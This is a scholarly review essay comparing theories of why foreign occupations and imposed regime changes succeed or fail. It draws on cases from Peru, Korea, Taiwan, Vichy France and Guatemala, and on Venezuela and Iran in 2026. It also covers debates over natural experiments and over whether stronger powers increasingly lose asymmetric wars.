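García Calderón was a weak president who had to compete with another Peruvian government, so he may have been unusually easy to remove. Marcum therefore adds the Soviet occupation of North Korea, where the authorities first worked with Cho Man-sik, a popular nationalist. In January 1946, they demanded that he endorse a plan to put Korea under an international trusteeship, a form of temporary foreign supervision. Cho refused and resigned, and despite his popularity, he and many of his supporters were arrested. The Soviets then promoted Kim Il-sung, another nationalist, who accepted the plan in return for the highest office.

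### Ruling by repression

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) examines economic gain rather than the political commitments that Marcum measures. He argues that ruthless conquerors can profit from modern industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate. His cases include the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet dealings with Eastern Europe during the Cold War.

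Many scholars expected industrial societies to be hard for a conqueror to exploit, because they tend to be strongly nationalist. Liberman argues that a modern economy also gives the conqueror more means of coercion and the conquered more reason to collaborate. Nationalism may make people hate an occupier without enabling them to stop it from taking what they produce.

In *Vassals can be good for you*, a skeptical review of Liberman's book, Danchev asked whether conquest paid in places such as Bosnia, Chechnya and Gaza. Liberman had advanced industrial economies in mind, which these places were not, so they limit how widely his argument applies more than they refute it.

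An occupation can be profitable and still fail by Marcum's definition. Germany extracted a great deal from Belgium and northern France in both world wars, but Marcum counts those occupations as failures because Germany lost the territory without securing its political goals. The two scholars could therefore both be right. Marcum did find that occupiers did better when they charged a country for the cost of occupying it, provided they weren't also stripping its resources. He suggests that the charge gives politicians a reason to settle quickly, as it did in Richelieu's France.

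Weisiger (2014), in *Victory without peace*, asks why conquest often ends a war but sometimes only turns it into a guerrilla war. He thinks conquerors have to deter resistance with a quick and often brutal response to the first signs of opposition. If early rebels go unpunished, others may conclude that it is safe to join them. He doesn't think conquerors can expect to follow the usual advice and win the "hearts and minds" of people they have just defeated in a conventional war. He tests the argument statistically and with two sets of paired case studies.

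Hazelton's *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* questions whether building a liberal, reforming government defeats insurgencies, given how much trouble great powers had when they tried it in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### Whether Weisiger and Marcum disagree

Weisiger recommends brutality if it comes early enough, whereas Marcum finds that coercing civilians lowers an occupier's chance of success from 50 to 33 percent. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in the targets of the violence. Marcum counts only sustained, officially supported coercion by the occupier's own troops that affects a large part of the civilian population, such as mass killings, mass arrests, deportations and forced labor. He excludes curfews, collective fines and violence against armed groups, so an occupier could brutally crush the first armed bands and still not count as coercing civilians. Marcum also favors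 punishing defiant politicians early.

The disagreement is real if the brutal response falls on civilians. Some scholars distinguish between punishing people for what they did and punishing them for the group they belong to. Marcum doesn't, because he thinks people under occupation judge the occupier by how severe the violence is and pay little attention to its purpose. His data can't test this assumption because he records both kinds of violence together.

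The timing of coercion could also matter, but Marcum records whether an occupier coerced civilians at any point, not when it began, and he acknowledges that his data can't establish whether coercion or insurgency came first. His cases suggest different answers. In Cilicia, in southern Turkey, atrocities by legionnaires in the French occupying force in 1918 may have cowed the population at first, but reprisals soon followed. In Peru, Chile responded mildly to the first guerrilla attacks and then took until 1883 to defeat the insurgents, as Weisiger would expect. Village-level studies that can date each reprisal and attack are better suited to settling the question.

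Weisiger and Marcum also explain different outcomes. Weisiger asks whether the fighting stops, and Marcum asks whether the occupier achieves its goals. Terror might stop the fighting without achieving those goals. Marcum notes that even where coercion prevents an insurgency, people may turn to passive resistance, as they did in German-occupied Belgium during the First World War.

He estimates that an insurgency lowers the chance of success by 28 percentage points and that coercing civilians lowers it by 17. If both effects were causal and could simply be added, coercion would raise the overall chance of success only by reducing the risk of an insurgency by more than about 60 percentage points. It could not do so in a country where that risk was below about 60 percent to begin with.

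## The view that fair and effective government wins acceptance

Edelstein and Marcum both assume that people under occupation would rather not have foreign rulers, but they disagree about how an occupier can cope with that. The sociologist Michael Hechter questions this assumption in *Alien Rule* (2013), arguing that foreigners can win people's acceptance if they govern well enough, so an occupation need not fail just because the rulers are foreign.

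Hechter defines alien rule as government by people whom the governed regard as foreigners. The term covers colonies and multinational states as well as occupations, and he extends it to companies and university departments. This gives him many cases, but in a lot of them the rulers meant to stay, so Edelstein would not count them as occupations.

### What counts as fair and effective

Hechter gave his two conditions in a talk, *Legitimating Alien Rule* (2015). Government is effective to the degree that people have access to a growing economy and to plenty of collective goods that suit their culture. Collective goods, such as roads, courts and public order, benefit everyone. Culture matters because an occupier could build many schools and still cause resentment by teaching only in its own language. Government is fair to the degree that rulers follow procedural justice, such as by applying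 the same rules to everyone and hearing people before deciding against them. Neither condition requires elections, so an authoritarian occupier could in principle meet both.

In the medieval Republic of Genoa, one of Hechter's cases, leading families fought one another for control of the city. From the 1190s the Genoese often hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a limited term. He belonged to none of the families, so each had less to fear from him than from a local rival. Internal divisions were the reason people in Genoa wanted a foreign ruler, whereas Edelstein sees such divisions as a danger to an occupier. But unlike the Genoese, people under occupation usually do not choose their ruler or know when the ruler will leave.

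Hechter accepts that occupiers start badly. In his chapter on occupation in *Alien Rule*, he points out that when foreign soldiers seize property or rape women, nobody knows whether the authorities will punish them. People dislike that uncertainty, and they also dislike losses that are sure to come. For native elites, occupation usually means a sure loss of authority.

He also concedes, in the book's *Conclusion*, that the record of alien rulers "often has been lamentable". His theory is about what would win acceptance, but an occupier that came for land or security may see little reason to pay for honest courts. Edelstein has a similar objection to explanations based on decent treatment. Comparing places that the same foreign power governed differently would help show how much good government matters.

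### Japanese rule in Taiwan and Korea

Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910, and held both until 1945. In *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea*, Hechter, Matesan and Hale (2009) asked why nationalists resisted more in Korea. They reasoned that a resistance movement needs a supply of willing participants and a demand for self-rule. The supply should grow when the foreign ruler strips native elites of traditional authority and gives them few incentives to collaborate. The demand should shrink when foreign rule is fair and effective.

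They concluded that the comparison supported both ideas. Resistance was weaker where native elites had more opportunities, and also where government was fairer. They also found that resistance was greatest in the earliest phases of foreign rule, whereas Edelstein expects people to lose patience as an occupation goes on.

In Korea, Japanese officials took over from the yangban, the scholar-officials who had run the old monarchy, most of whom Japan co-opted or dismissed. Japan relied heavily on military police in its first decade of rule. In March 1919, hundreds of thousands of Koreans demonstrated for independence, and Japanese forces killed many of them. Japan then loosened its rule somewhat and allowed Korean-language newspapers, but it also enlarged the police. No later protest against Japanese rule reached the same scale, and either the looser rule or the larger police force could be the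 reason.

At first, Japanese troops in Taiwan met armed resistance in one region after another as they moved south from Taipei, and Japan fought two colonial wars to control the whole island. According to Chu and Lin, the colonial government relied heavily on coercion in this early stage, then co-opted selected Taiwanese, and later allowed limited elections. Between 1921 and 1934, Taiwanese activists repeatedly petitioned the Japanese parliament for an elected assembly of their own, a much milder demand than independence.

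The two colonies differed in more than Japan's policies. Korea had been a state for centuries, with a common language and recognized borders, and many Koreans regarded the Japanese as equals at best. Taiwan had been a province of the Chinese empire. The treaty that transferred it to Japan also gave its inhabitants two years to sell their property and leave, which offered some of Japan's strongest opponents a way to avoid Japanese rule. Koreans would probably have resisted more than the Taiwanese even if Japan had governed both colonies identically.

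Fairness is also hard to rate. Matsuzaki describes the colonial governments of both Taiwan and Korea as "highly authoritarian", so any difference between them was a matter of degree. Historians of colonial Korea have long been split into two camps, which *The Colonial Origins of Neofamilism* calls orthodox and revisionist, and a scholar's rating of Japanese government there would depend partly on which camp the scholar trusted.

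The evidence is better for the part of the theory about elites. Reo Matsuzaki has also compared Japanese-ruled Taiwan with the Philippines under American rule. The Weatherhead East Asian Institute's summary of his book says that local elites in Taiwan served Japan as obedient and effective intermediaries. The book argues that state-building despite popular resistance depends on winning over local elites instead of the broad population, and on giving those elites the power to discipline everyone else. If that is right, Japan could have kept Taiwan quiet by treating a small group well, without being especially fair to the rest.

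### What collaborators want

Occupiers need collaborators because they rarely have enough people who speak the language and know the country. Marcum concentrates on the politicians who act as an occupier's agents, but occupiers also need people to collect taxes, run the courts, direct the police and inform on rebels. The hope of better government is only one of several reasons people might do this work.

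Many officials stay in their jobs under occupation. The Hague Regulations require an occupier to enforce the country's existing laws as far as its military needs allow, while the old government remains the legal sovereign. *Initial Choices and Conditions* explains that, on this understanding, it made sense for civil servants, mayors, judges and police officers to keep working even while their government defied the invader from exile. They could believe they were serving their own country. An occupier can therefore inherit a working administration without having won much acceptance.

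Some collaborators want help against enemies at home. In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018) studied France under Nazi occupation, where Marshal Philippe Pétain's Vichy government collaborated with Germany despite opportunities to fight on in 1940 or abandon Germany later. Right-wing nationalists regarded the French left as a threat to the nation and used the occupation to suppress it. Many resisters were nationalists too, so nationalism alone can't explain which side people chose. Kocher and colleagues attribute the choice to domestic political competition and the international situation.

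This fits poorly with Edelstein's account, in which nationalism is mainly a source of resistance. It doesn't support Hechter's fairness condition either, because the right-wing collaborators wanted a government that would treat their opponents unfairly.

Loyalty to a leader can matter as well. Pétain became a national hero at the battle of Verdun in 1916. The army rotated regiments through the battle, and 53 percent of French line regiments happened to serve under his command. *Heroes and Villains*, an economics article, treated this rotation as a natural experiment and used intelligence files on 95,314 people to measure collaboration with the Nazis. Municipalities whose regiments had served under Pétain produced 7 percent more collaborators than others. A critical post on a statistics blog, also titled *Heroes and Villains* (2024), describes the dispute that followed and concludes that the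 article doesn't reveal much about support for fascism. Even if the estimate is right, a 7 percent difference leaves most collaboration unexplained.

People also have to consider who will be in charge later. *National Identity after Conquest* mathematically models conquerors who reward people for adopting the conqueror's national identity and discriminate against those who refuse. Whether this works depends on how long people expect the occupation to last. Other kinds of collaboration raise the same concern, since a policeman who works for the occupier may have to answer to his neighbors when it leaves. In Peru, Iglesias lost power two years after giving Chile the treaty it wanted. Edelstein recommends that occupiers make a believable promise to leave, but this could frighten off the collaborators they need.

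### The demarcation line in France

In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) tried to measure whether giving local people more authority reduces resistance. Simply comparing occupations wouldn't answer this, because occupiers may hand over authority in places that were already calm. Ferwerda and Miller instead treated the armistice of June 1940 as a natural experiment. It divided most of France into two zones. Germany occupied the north and the Atlantic coast, and the Vichy government ran most of the south.

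Ferwerda and Miller argued that the exact route of the line between the zones was locally arbitrary. If so, municipalities just north of the line should have been much like those just south of it, apart from who governed them. This kind of comparison is called a regression discontinuity design. If an outcome jumps at a boundary and nothing else changes there, researchers can attribute the jump to the boundary. Ferwerda and Miller found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side.

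They credited political co-optation. Groups that shared in governing resisted less, and violence was greater in areas dominated by groups that Vichy excluded. This would support Hechter's point about elites more than his point about fairness, since Vichy persecuted Jews and the left.

The French defense ministry's booklet *La ligne de démarcation* partly supports their premise. It describes the line's route as abstract and arbitrary, cutting through municipalities, fields and woods, but adds that the Germans changed it in places to suit their whims or needs.

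Kocher and Monteiro (2016) replied in *Lines of Demarcation* that the Germans had drawn the line to keep important railways. Three days before the armistice talks, Hitler met his senior generals to settle the terms. General Alfred Jodl drew the proposed boundary on a map so that two routes would stay under German control. One ran across central France to Nantes, and the other from Tours through Bordeaux to the Spanish border.

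Those railways were also the Resistance's main target. At least 66 percent of the sabotage in Ferwerda and Miller's data was against railways. Double-track lines, generally the most important, ran through only 17 percent of the municipalities in the four departments they studied, but 78 percent of the sabotage took place in those municipalities. Near the boundary, the German side had 2.5 to 4 times as much double track as the Vichy side.

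The table shows the average number of acts of sabotage per municipality within ten kilometers of the line. Kocher and Monteiro calculated these figures from Ferwerda and Miller's counts, leaving out municipalities that the line crossed.

| Municipalities | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Without one | 0.12 | 0.09 |

A railway made a very large difference, while the zone made a small one that could easily be due to chance. Kocher and Monteiro also used their own data to study armed attacks on Germans and collaborators. After accounting for railways, they found more attacks on the Vichy side in six of eight comparisons, but none of the eight differences was statistically significant.

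The dates are an even bigger problem. Germany moved troops into the Vichy zone in November 1942 and dismantled the line early the next year. Of the 686 acts of sabotage with complete dates, only 32 came before then. More than half of the recorded events came after the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, when the Resistance was helping to stop German troops and supplies from reaching the front. By then, fighters from the former Vichy zone could travel a few kilometers to blow up a railway on the other side, so the location of an attack is weak evidence of how local people felt about their government.

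Ferwerda and Miller answered in 2015 that German commanders had adjusted the line locally for many reasons. They also reported that railway sabotage remained higher in the German zone after they accounted for the total length of track, counting a kilometer of double track as two kilometers of single track. Kocher and Monteiro objected that minor single-track lines hardly mattered to either army, so including them hid the effect of the important ones. When Ferwerda and Miller compared sabotage per kilometer of multiple-track railway alone, the difference between the zones was not statistically significant.

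Kocher and Monteiro have the stronger argument. Even if the Germans had not been thinking about railways, such a large railway imbalance at the line would still make the comparison unreliable. They also conclude in *Lines of Demarcation* that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the historical research behind it. But they have not shown that Vichy's authority made no difference. Within five kilometers of the line, municipalities with double-track railways averaged 3.4 acts of sabotage in the German zone and 2.3 in the Vichy zone, though 31 municipalities are too few to tell whether this difference was real.

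The two sides agree more about who resisted. In *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, Monteiro and Kocher describe a database they built from about 160,000 file cards that French historians compiled after the war. Their preliminary finding is that both German repression and French resistance in a place depended on how common left-wing and right-wing extremists were there. They link this to an old view among historians that the French right attacked the left under German protection and so drove it to take up arms. Ferwerda and Miller likewise found more violence where excluded groups were strong. An occupier that hands power to one faction may gain that faction's help but also the other's hatred, so the effect on total resistance depends on how strong each faction is.

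### Telling acceptance from submission

Hechter's critics can reply that people in a quiet country may simply be frightened or disarmed. This is the hardest objection to his theory because effective repression would also produce the lack of resistance that he expects from good government.

Japan's land survey in Taiwan fits both explanations, since it may have made Japanese rule more acceptable and certainly made it harder to fight. The survey settled who owned what, which the previous government had never done, and people benefit from clear title to their land. But it also gave the colonial government detailed maps of the villages and lists of who was entitled to live in each. Taiwan Today reports that crime and resistance then fell markedly because rebels could no longer hide.

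Better evidence would come from cases where a ruler's power to punish changes but the quality of its government doesn't. If people have accepted the ruler, resistance should rise little when that power weakens. In East Germany, Soviet troops put down an uprising in June 1953, and no unrest on that scale followed until 1989, when the Soviet Union declined to intervene and the regime quickly collapsed. Few people would now take those 36 quiet years as proof that people had accepted the regime.

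Lawrence found that mass nationalist protest in the French empire arose only where something had disrupted French authority. Lawrence argues that nationalism is not an automatic response to foreign rule, so the disruption may have helped create the demand for independence, rather than only giving people who already wanted it a chance to act.

The opposite test is to look for places where the government became fairer while policing stayed the same. A drop in resistance there would support Hechter, especially if it came soon after the change and was greatest among those who benefited. Researchers could also look for cooperation that nobody enforces, such as people taking private disputes to the foreign ruler's courts when they could settle them elsewhere.

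Even free elections can be hard to interpret. In Corsica, which belongs to France but has its own language and culture, Siroky and colleagues (2020) found that cultural distinctiveness was associated with nationalist voting only where a thriving private sector offered an alternative to depending on the state. Corsicans who rely on the state may vote to protect their incomes without feeling loyal to it. Hechter could reasonably call this acceptance, because material benefits are part of effective government, but it would probably last only as long as the benefits did.

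The surrender in 1945 came close to testing whether the Taiwanese had accepted Japanese rule, because Japan could no longer punish them. Many welcomed the return of Chinese rule, so the earlier quiet had not reflected deep attachment to Japan. But in February 1947 they rose against the new Chinese government, which they found corrupt and overbearing, and its troops killed thousands of them. Sharing a nationality with their rulers had not been enough to win their acceptance either, which supports Hechter's broader claim that people care how they are governed. Many Taiwanese later remembered the Japanese more kindly, but those memories are poor evidence of what they had thought under Japanese rule, because by then they were comparing it with what replaced it.

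## The view that imposed regime change causes civil war

Downes argues in *Catastrophic Success* that overthrowing another country's government often leads to civil war there, however carefully the intervening state plans. In a passage quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021), he writes that the drawbacks are "built into the enterprise itself" and that more skill or money can't fully remove them. He is less hopeful than Edelstein, Marcum and Hechter, who each describe something that can make foreign control easier.

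### How removing a government can start a war

Downes calls his first mechanism military disintegration. An invader can defeat an army without capturing most of its soldiers. Those who scatter into the countryside have military training, often still have their weapons, and have lost their pay and standing. They can become the core of an insurgency against the new government.

This happened in Cambodia, one of the examples in the 2011 essay by Downes that Artepolitica reposted. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and quickly beat the ruling communist movement, the Khmer Rouge, in conventional battles. But Pol Pot, other leaders and many of their fighters escaped to the jungle along the Thai and Laotian borders. For about a decade, they fought Vietnamese troops and the government Vietnam had installed.

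Many people blame the insurgency in Iraq on Paul Bremer, the American administrator who formally disbanded the Iraqi army in 2003. Downes emphasizes that the army had already fallen apart during the invasion, so Bremer's order made an existing problem worse. This weakens the case that one bad decision caused the insurgency, but it doesn't show that the insurgency was unavoidable, because soldiers who had gone home might have come back if the Americans had recalled and paid them.

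The second mechanism, the competing principals problem, extends Marcum's principal-agent model. Downes adds the local ruler's own people as a second principal alongside the foreign power. The two usually want different things, so a ruler who pleases one angers the other, as Iglesias did in Peru.

Guatemala shows how the same problem can lead to a long war. After the CIA helped depose Árbenz in 1954, US-supported leaders reversed his popular land reform, which had given peasants land taken from large owners such as the United Fruit Company. President Miguel Ydígoras Fuentes later let the CIA train Cuban exiles in Guatemala for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, which alienated many of his own officers. A rebellion broke out in November 1960, and the civil war that followed lasted more than thirty years and killed about 200,000 people. The Guatemalan army had not broken up in 1954, so military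 disintegration can't explain this war.

### The record since 1816

Drawing on roughly a hundred cases, Downes reported in a 2011 essay that more than 40 percent of states that experienced a foreign-imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years. That is about 5 percent a year if the risk is constant. The essay mainly concerns countries where the new ruler had not held power before, so the figure may not apply where a foreign power restored a former ruler.

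Replacing only the ruler is the most common of the three types of regime change and, according to Downes, the most likely to lead to civil war. Restorations are much safer. Good Authority's *Foreign Imposed Regime Change and Civil War*, a commentary on a 2010 version of the research, reports that Downes found a clear increase in risk when the intervening state installed a new leader rather than restoring one who had recently been overthrown. A restored government usually has its own supporters and institutions, so it depends less on the intervening state.

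Rebuilding a country's whole system disturbs it more than replacing only the ruler, so it is surprising that replacing the ruler should be riskier. The countries involved may explain part of the difference. West Germany and Japan, which both had institutional changes, had advantages that made civil war unlikely, such as strong bureaucracies and fairly homogeneous populations. Institutional changes are more dangerous in poor or ethnically divided countries. Downes also checked whether the places that had leadership changes already differed from those that had the other types in ways associated with civil war.

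Some of the violence in these cases was very one-sided. In 1919, a Romanian invasion removed Hungary's communist government, and the campaign of terror under the next ruler, Miklós Horthy, killed roughly 5,000 actual or supposed communists and sympathizers. Downes cites this as an example of civil war arising from efforts to suppress the remnants of an old regime. Other scholars might call it a purge, and the 40 percent figure depends partly on how such cases are classified.

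In *Taking the Gamble*, a reply to Downes's essay, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that these figures will change many leaders' minds. He thinks American leaders usually know that regime change can bring civil war, but go ahead because they don't care, want something else that it can deliver, or think the alternatives are worse. During the Cold War, the main US aim in Latin America was to prevent left-leaning governments, and Fearon considers the policy arguably effective on those terms. He makes an exception for Iraq, where he thinks US leaders did fail to plan for what would follow.

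Fearon's argument shows that an intervention can succeed for the intervening state even when civil war follows, which is consistent with the view that regime change causes civil war. Edelstein judges an occupation only by the occupier's interests. By that test, the war in Guatemala, though a catastrophe for Guatemalans, would count against the United States mainly if it harmed American interests.

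### Damage to the state

The other main study of this question, Peic and Reiter's *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* (2010), puts more weight on the physical and administrative damage that wars cause. Peic and Reiter argue that regime change makes civil war more likely when it weakens the state's practical ability to govern its territory (its infrastructural power). They also expect a higher risk when the intervener changes political institutions as well as the leader.

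Reiter (2011), in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, explains how the damage from regime change leads to civil war. Fighting or bombing may wreck the capital, along with bridges, railways, farms and factories. The victor may disband the army and ban officials of the old regime from public service, including those who ran the utilities and schools. The new government then can't supply clean water, electricity or food, so more people are willing to support rebels. It also lacks the soldiers and police to deter them. In Iraq, dismissing members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs disrupted water and power supplies, which Reiter says fueled the insurgency.

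Peic and Reiter tested the argument with a statistical model designed for rare events, since civil wars begin in only a small share of years. They counted a regime change as a possible cause of civil war for five years afterward. They concluded that war between states and institutional change were both "virtually necessary" for an imposed regime change to cause a civil war, though the two together did not always produce one.

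According to Reiter's summary, regime change following an interstate war makes civil war eight times more likely, but the initial risk is usually small. If a country's yearly chance of civil war rose from 1 percent to 8 percent, its chance over five years would rise from about 5 percent to about 34 percent. Most such countries would still avoid civil war during that period.

| | Downes | Peic and Reiter |
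|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 1816–2008 | 1920–2004 |
| Period after regime change | Ten years | Five years |
| Riskiest kind of change | New ruler only | New ruler and new institutions |
| Defeat in an interstate war | Increases the risk | Virtually necessary |

Both studies find that regime change is more dangerous after a defeat in war. Their findings on institutions differ, which may be partly because they use different time limits. Guatemala's rebellion began more than six years after Árbenz fell, so a five-year limit would exclude it. Such limits matter most for leadership changes if trouble between a ruler, his patron and his people builds slowly, while the effects of a shattered army appear quickly.

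Peic and Reiter's finding about institutions also depends on how they measured institutional change. When they used another research team's measure, they found no statistically significant relationship with civil war. They point out that none of the regime changes that installed a democracy without an interstate war led to a civil war, but there have been few such cases. Their evidence about the effects of war is stronger.

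Germany and Japan are difficult cases for any theory that destruction causes civil war, because both were in ruins in 1945 and neither had one. Edelstein even argues that destruction helps an occupier by making people want its help. Both views can be right if the outcome depends on whether somebody governs after the old state collapses. In Japan, the Americans had a large army and worked through Japanese officials, so people who needed food and order had authorities to turn to. In Iraq in 2003, the Americans removed many of the officials and had no Iraqi army to work with.

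### Why the effect of foreign troops is unclear

Reiter and Peic were unable to confirm that occupation troops made civil war more likely after a regime change. Reiter still wrote in 2011 that few things are more likely to make people support an insurgency than foreign soldiers on their soil.

If occupying troops do make civil war more likely, the effect would be hard to detect. Troops usually stay after the same wars that wreck the state, so it is difficult to separate the damage done by the war from the resentment caused by the soldiers. Intervening states also send more troops where they expect trouble, which would make the troops look more dangerous than they are. But soldiers can anger people and suppress rebels at the same time, and if the two roughly cancel out, a statistical model may show no effect.

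Peic and Reiter also tried adding years around the Second World War when fifteen countries, including Norway, Poland and Ethiopia, were under foreign occupation or had been annexed. This added sixty country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), and a civil war began in only one, in Yugoslavia in 1942. But the count evidently leaves out much of the armed resistance to the occupiers, such as that in Poland. It therefore shows that civil wars, as Peic and Reiter defined them, rarely began under foreign rule, but not that foreign troops provoke little violence.

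The effect of troops is best treated as unknown. Their numbers, behavior and length of stay probably matter more than whether any are present.

### Whether these countries were heading for civil war anyway

Foreign powers often intervene in countries that are already violent, so a selection effect could explain part of the link between imposed regime change and civil war. Brookings' *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They're wrong* points out that Libya's civil war had started before NATO intervened against Muammar Qaddafi in 2011.

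If a war and an intervention begin in the same year, yearly data can't show which came first. An intervention can also change a war it did not start. According to Good Authority, outside intervention probably prolonged the fighting in Libya by preventing Qaddafi from winning quickly.

Downes first responds to this objection by matching countries on characteristics such as region, level of democracy and economic development. This deals with the simplest version of the objection, that intervening states target poor autocracies, which have more civil wars. But matched countries can still differ in ways the data don't record. Two countries might have the same income and kind of government, but only one might have officers plotting a coup. A foreign power with good intelligence could know about the plot and choose that moment to act.

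Downes's second test compares successful attempts at regime change with failed ones. In both groups, a foreign power tried to remove the government, so a difference in how often civil war followed can't be due simply to which governments foreign powers target. He also checks whether the two groups differed beforehand in other factors associated with civil war.

Failed attempts at regime change are a demanding comparison for successful ones, because many of the failures were violent too. The United States tried to bring down governments in Nicaragua and Angola by supporting rebels, which fed civil wars without changing the regime. If civil wars are still more common after successes, that is fairly strong evidence for Downes's view. The comparison accounts for selection in which countries are targeted, but not in which attempts succeed. A government whose army is already disloyal is easier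 to overthrow, and its country may also be more likely to have a civil war.

Ray also argues that Downes should not have controlled for intervening variables, which lie on the path between cause and effect. If an invasion makes a country poorer and poverty then helps to cause a civil war, a model that holds income fixed leaves out part of the invasion's effect on the risk of civil war. Ray would control only for factors that affect the chances of both regime change and civil war.

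Downes still concludes after these tests that imposed regime change increases the risk of civil war. This is probably right, at least when a foreign power installs a new ruler, in large part because of the case histories. In Cambodia and Iraq, men from the defeated regime's forces took up arms against the new order, and it is hard to see how they would have done so if their regime had stayed in power. The size of the average effect is much less certain. Reiter's factor of eight would be too high if the governments that lost these wars were already unusually vulnerable to revolt.

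### Venezuela since January 2026

After US forces seized Maduro, President Donald Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela until it could arrange a transition. Within days, Toft (2026) warned in *Can the US 'run' Venezuela?* that governing by coercion can harden resistance and turn local political failures into contests of national pride.

Peic and Reiter's results suggest that a civil war in Venezuela is unlikely, because the raid did not grow into a long war and the old institutions survived. Downes's results, however, put the country in the most dangerous category, because only the ruler changed. The army did not break up, and The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) describes the generals as among the main holders of power. If a civil war does come, the competing principals problem is therefore the more likely cause.

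Delcy Rodríguez has so far managed both principals mainly by delaying. By June, she was giving way to the American agenda while keeping conditions of her own for the transition, according to Nederr's *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU, pero se reserva condiciones*. In September, she and Trump met for fifteen minutes and discussed the need for elections. Runrun.es' *La reunión entre Trump y Rodríguez asomó la posibilidad de unas elecciones* (2026) reported that a vote might take place in 2027 or 2028. In October, she promised elections, guarantees for protesters and a review of court cases, but gave no timetable, according to Montero's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no fija fecha*.

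She was still acting president in mid-November. When The New Yorker asked whether she would run, she answered "I don't know", according to *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (Mann, 2026).

Delay doesn't yet seem to have lost her Washington's support. *Sin elecciones a la vista* (Rey Maté 2026) reported in September that the US government's position was that Venezuela was not ready for a democratic vote. She may face more strain with Venezuelans who expected Maduro's removal to bring an election, or with the generals if Washington eventually asks for a vote that threatens their position.

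Venezuela has avoided civil war for eleven months, but this is weak evidence against Downes because his ten-year period runs until January 2036, and most countries would avoid civil war even at a 40 percent risk. Responsible Statecraft's *Venezuela blowback may have a long fuse. It always does* (2026) traces later revolutions, insurgencies and dictatorships in Latin America to American interventions in the early twentieth century. Some of those links may be real, but a longer gap leaves more other causes to consider, and a theory with no time limit could never be proved wrong.

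### Iran since February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their aims included overthrowing the Islamic Republic and stopping it from getting nuclear weapons. Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and Trump told Iranians to "take over your government" once the attacks were over. In *An Unlearned Lesson*, Jackson (2026) wrote in July that the regime had survived without making major concessions on its nuclear program. He thinks Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confused military strength with the ability to produce a political result, and expected too much from killing leaders.

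The Islamic Republic was still in power in early November, with Mojtaba Khamenei, the dead leader's son, as supreme leader. The United States was maintaining a blockade, and control of the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil and gas, remained contested. The war had also hurt Trump politically at home. Cole (2026) reported in *Iran achieved regime change in America* that Trump partly blamed Iran for the Republicans' loss of both houses of Congress in that month's elections.

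Iran is best classified as a failed attempt at regime change. Downes's 2011 definition requires the attackers to install a successor, and they killed Ali Khamenei without doing so. A list that counted his death as a regime change would group a regime that survived with others that collapsed.

The conditions for both of Downes's mechanisms have been largely absent. There was no full ground invasion to break up the Iranian forces, and the new leader is not beholden to a foreign patron. The state has still suffered heavily. In *A War Launched on Assumptions That Proved Wrong*, an interview with Memarian, the international affairs scholar Vali Nasr described the devastation of the country's infrastructure and economy and argued that it was bound to transform Iran.

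That makes Iran a useful case for separating two possible causes of civil war, damage to the state and replacement of its government. In most of the wars that Peic and Reiter studied, the victor did both, but Iran's government has not been replaced. A civil war there in the next few years would suggest that damaging a state is dangerous even when its rulers stay in place. If the Islamic Republic stays in control, that would fit Downes's view that the danger comes from removing a government, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that the regime was strong enough to survive the bombing and its opponents.

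## The view that weaker sides increasingly defeat stronger ones

A foreign power that faces an armed revolt after an intervention is usually far stronger than the rebels. In the nineteenth century the stronger side won most asymmetric wars, in which one side has far greater material power than the other, but in the second half of the twentieth it failed to win about half of them. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) traced this change through two centuries of such wars. Its list mixes colonial conquests, rebellions and wars between states.

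He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure because powerful states have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as asymmetric if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. For the American war in Vietnam, the ratio was about 53 to 1.

His appendix lists 197 wars and gives a result for all but one. The table groups them by the year they began. Stalemates and unfinished wars count as failures for the stronger side.

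| War began | Wars | Stronger side failed to win | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 15 | 19% |
| 1900–49 | 42 | 15 | 36% |
| 1950–98 | 44 | 23 | 52% |

Population and troop numbers don't account for weapons, training or industry. The appendix records the Second Opium War (1856–60), which Britain and France won, as a failure for the stronger side, so it must count China as stronger. By the same measure, Israel must have been the weaker side when it won the Six-Day War of 1967. Few people would call either result an upset. But such cases occur in both centuries, so they probably didn't create the trend.

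### Who cares more about winning

In a 1975 article, *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Andrew Mack argued that the stronger side can lose because it has less reason to win. Only the weaker side is fighting for survival, so a long war becomes a political problem for the stronger side first. The public gets tired of the war in a democracy, while rival members of the elite turn against it in an authoritarian state. The government may then withdraw without losing on the battlefield, as the United States did in Vietnam.

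Portugal fits the authoritarian version of Mack's argument. From the early 1960s, it fought independence movements in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. In April 1974, army officers who wanted to end the wars overthrew the dictatorship, and Portugal soon gave up all three colonies.

Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought the Boers in South Africa partly because it thought it had to control the sea route around the Cape to hold India, and American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility. He adds that Mack can't explain why some lopsided wars end quickly while others drag on. And if a large gap in power always produced a gap in determination, weaker sides should have done about as well in 1850 as in 1970.

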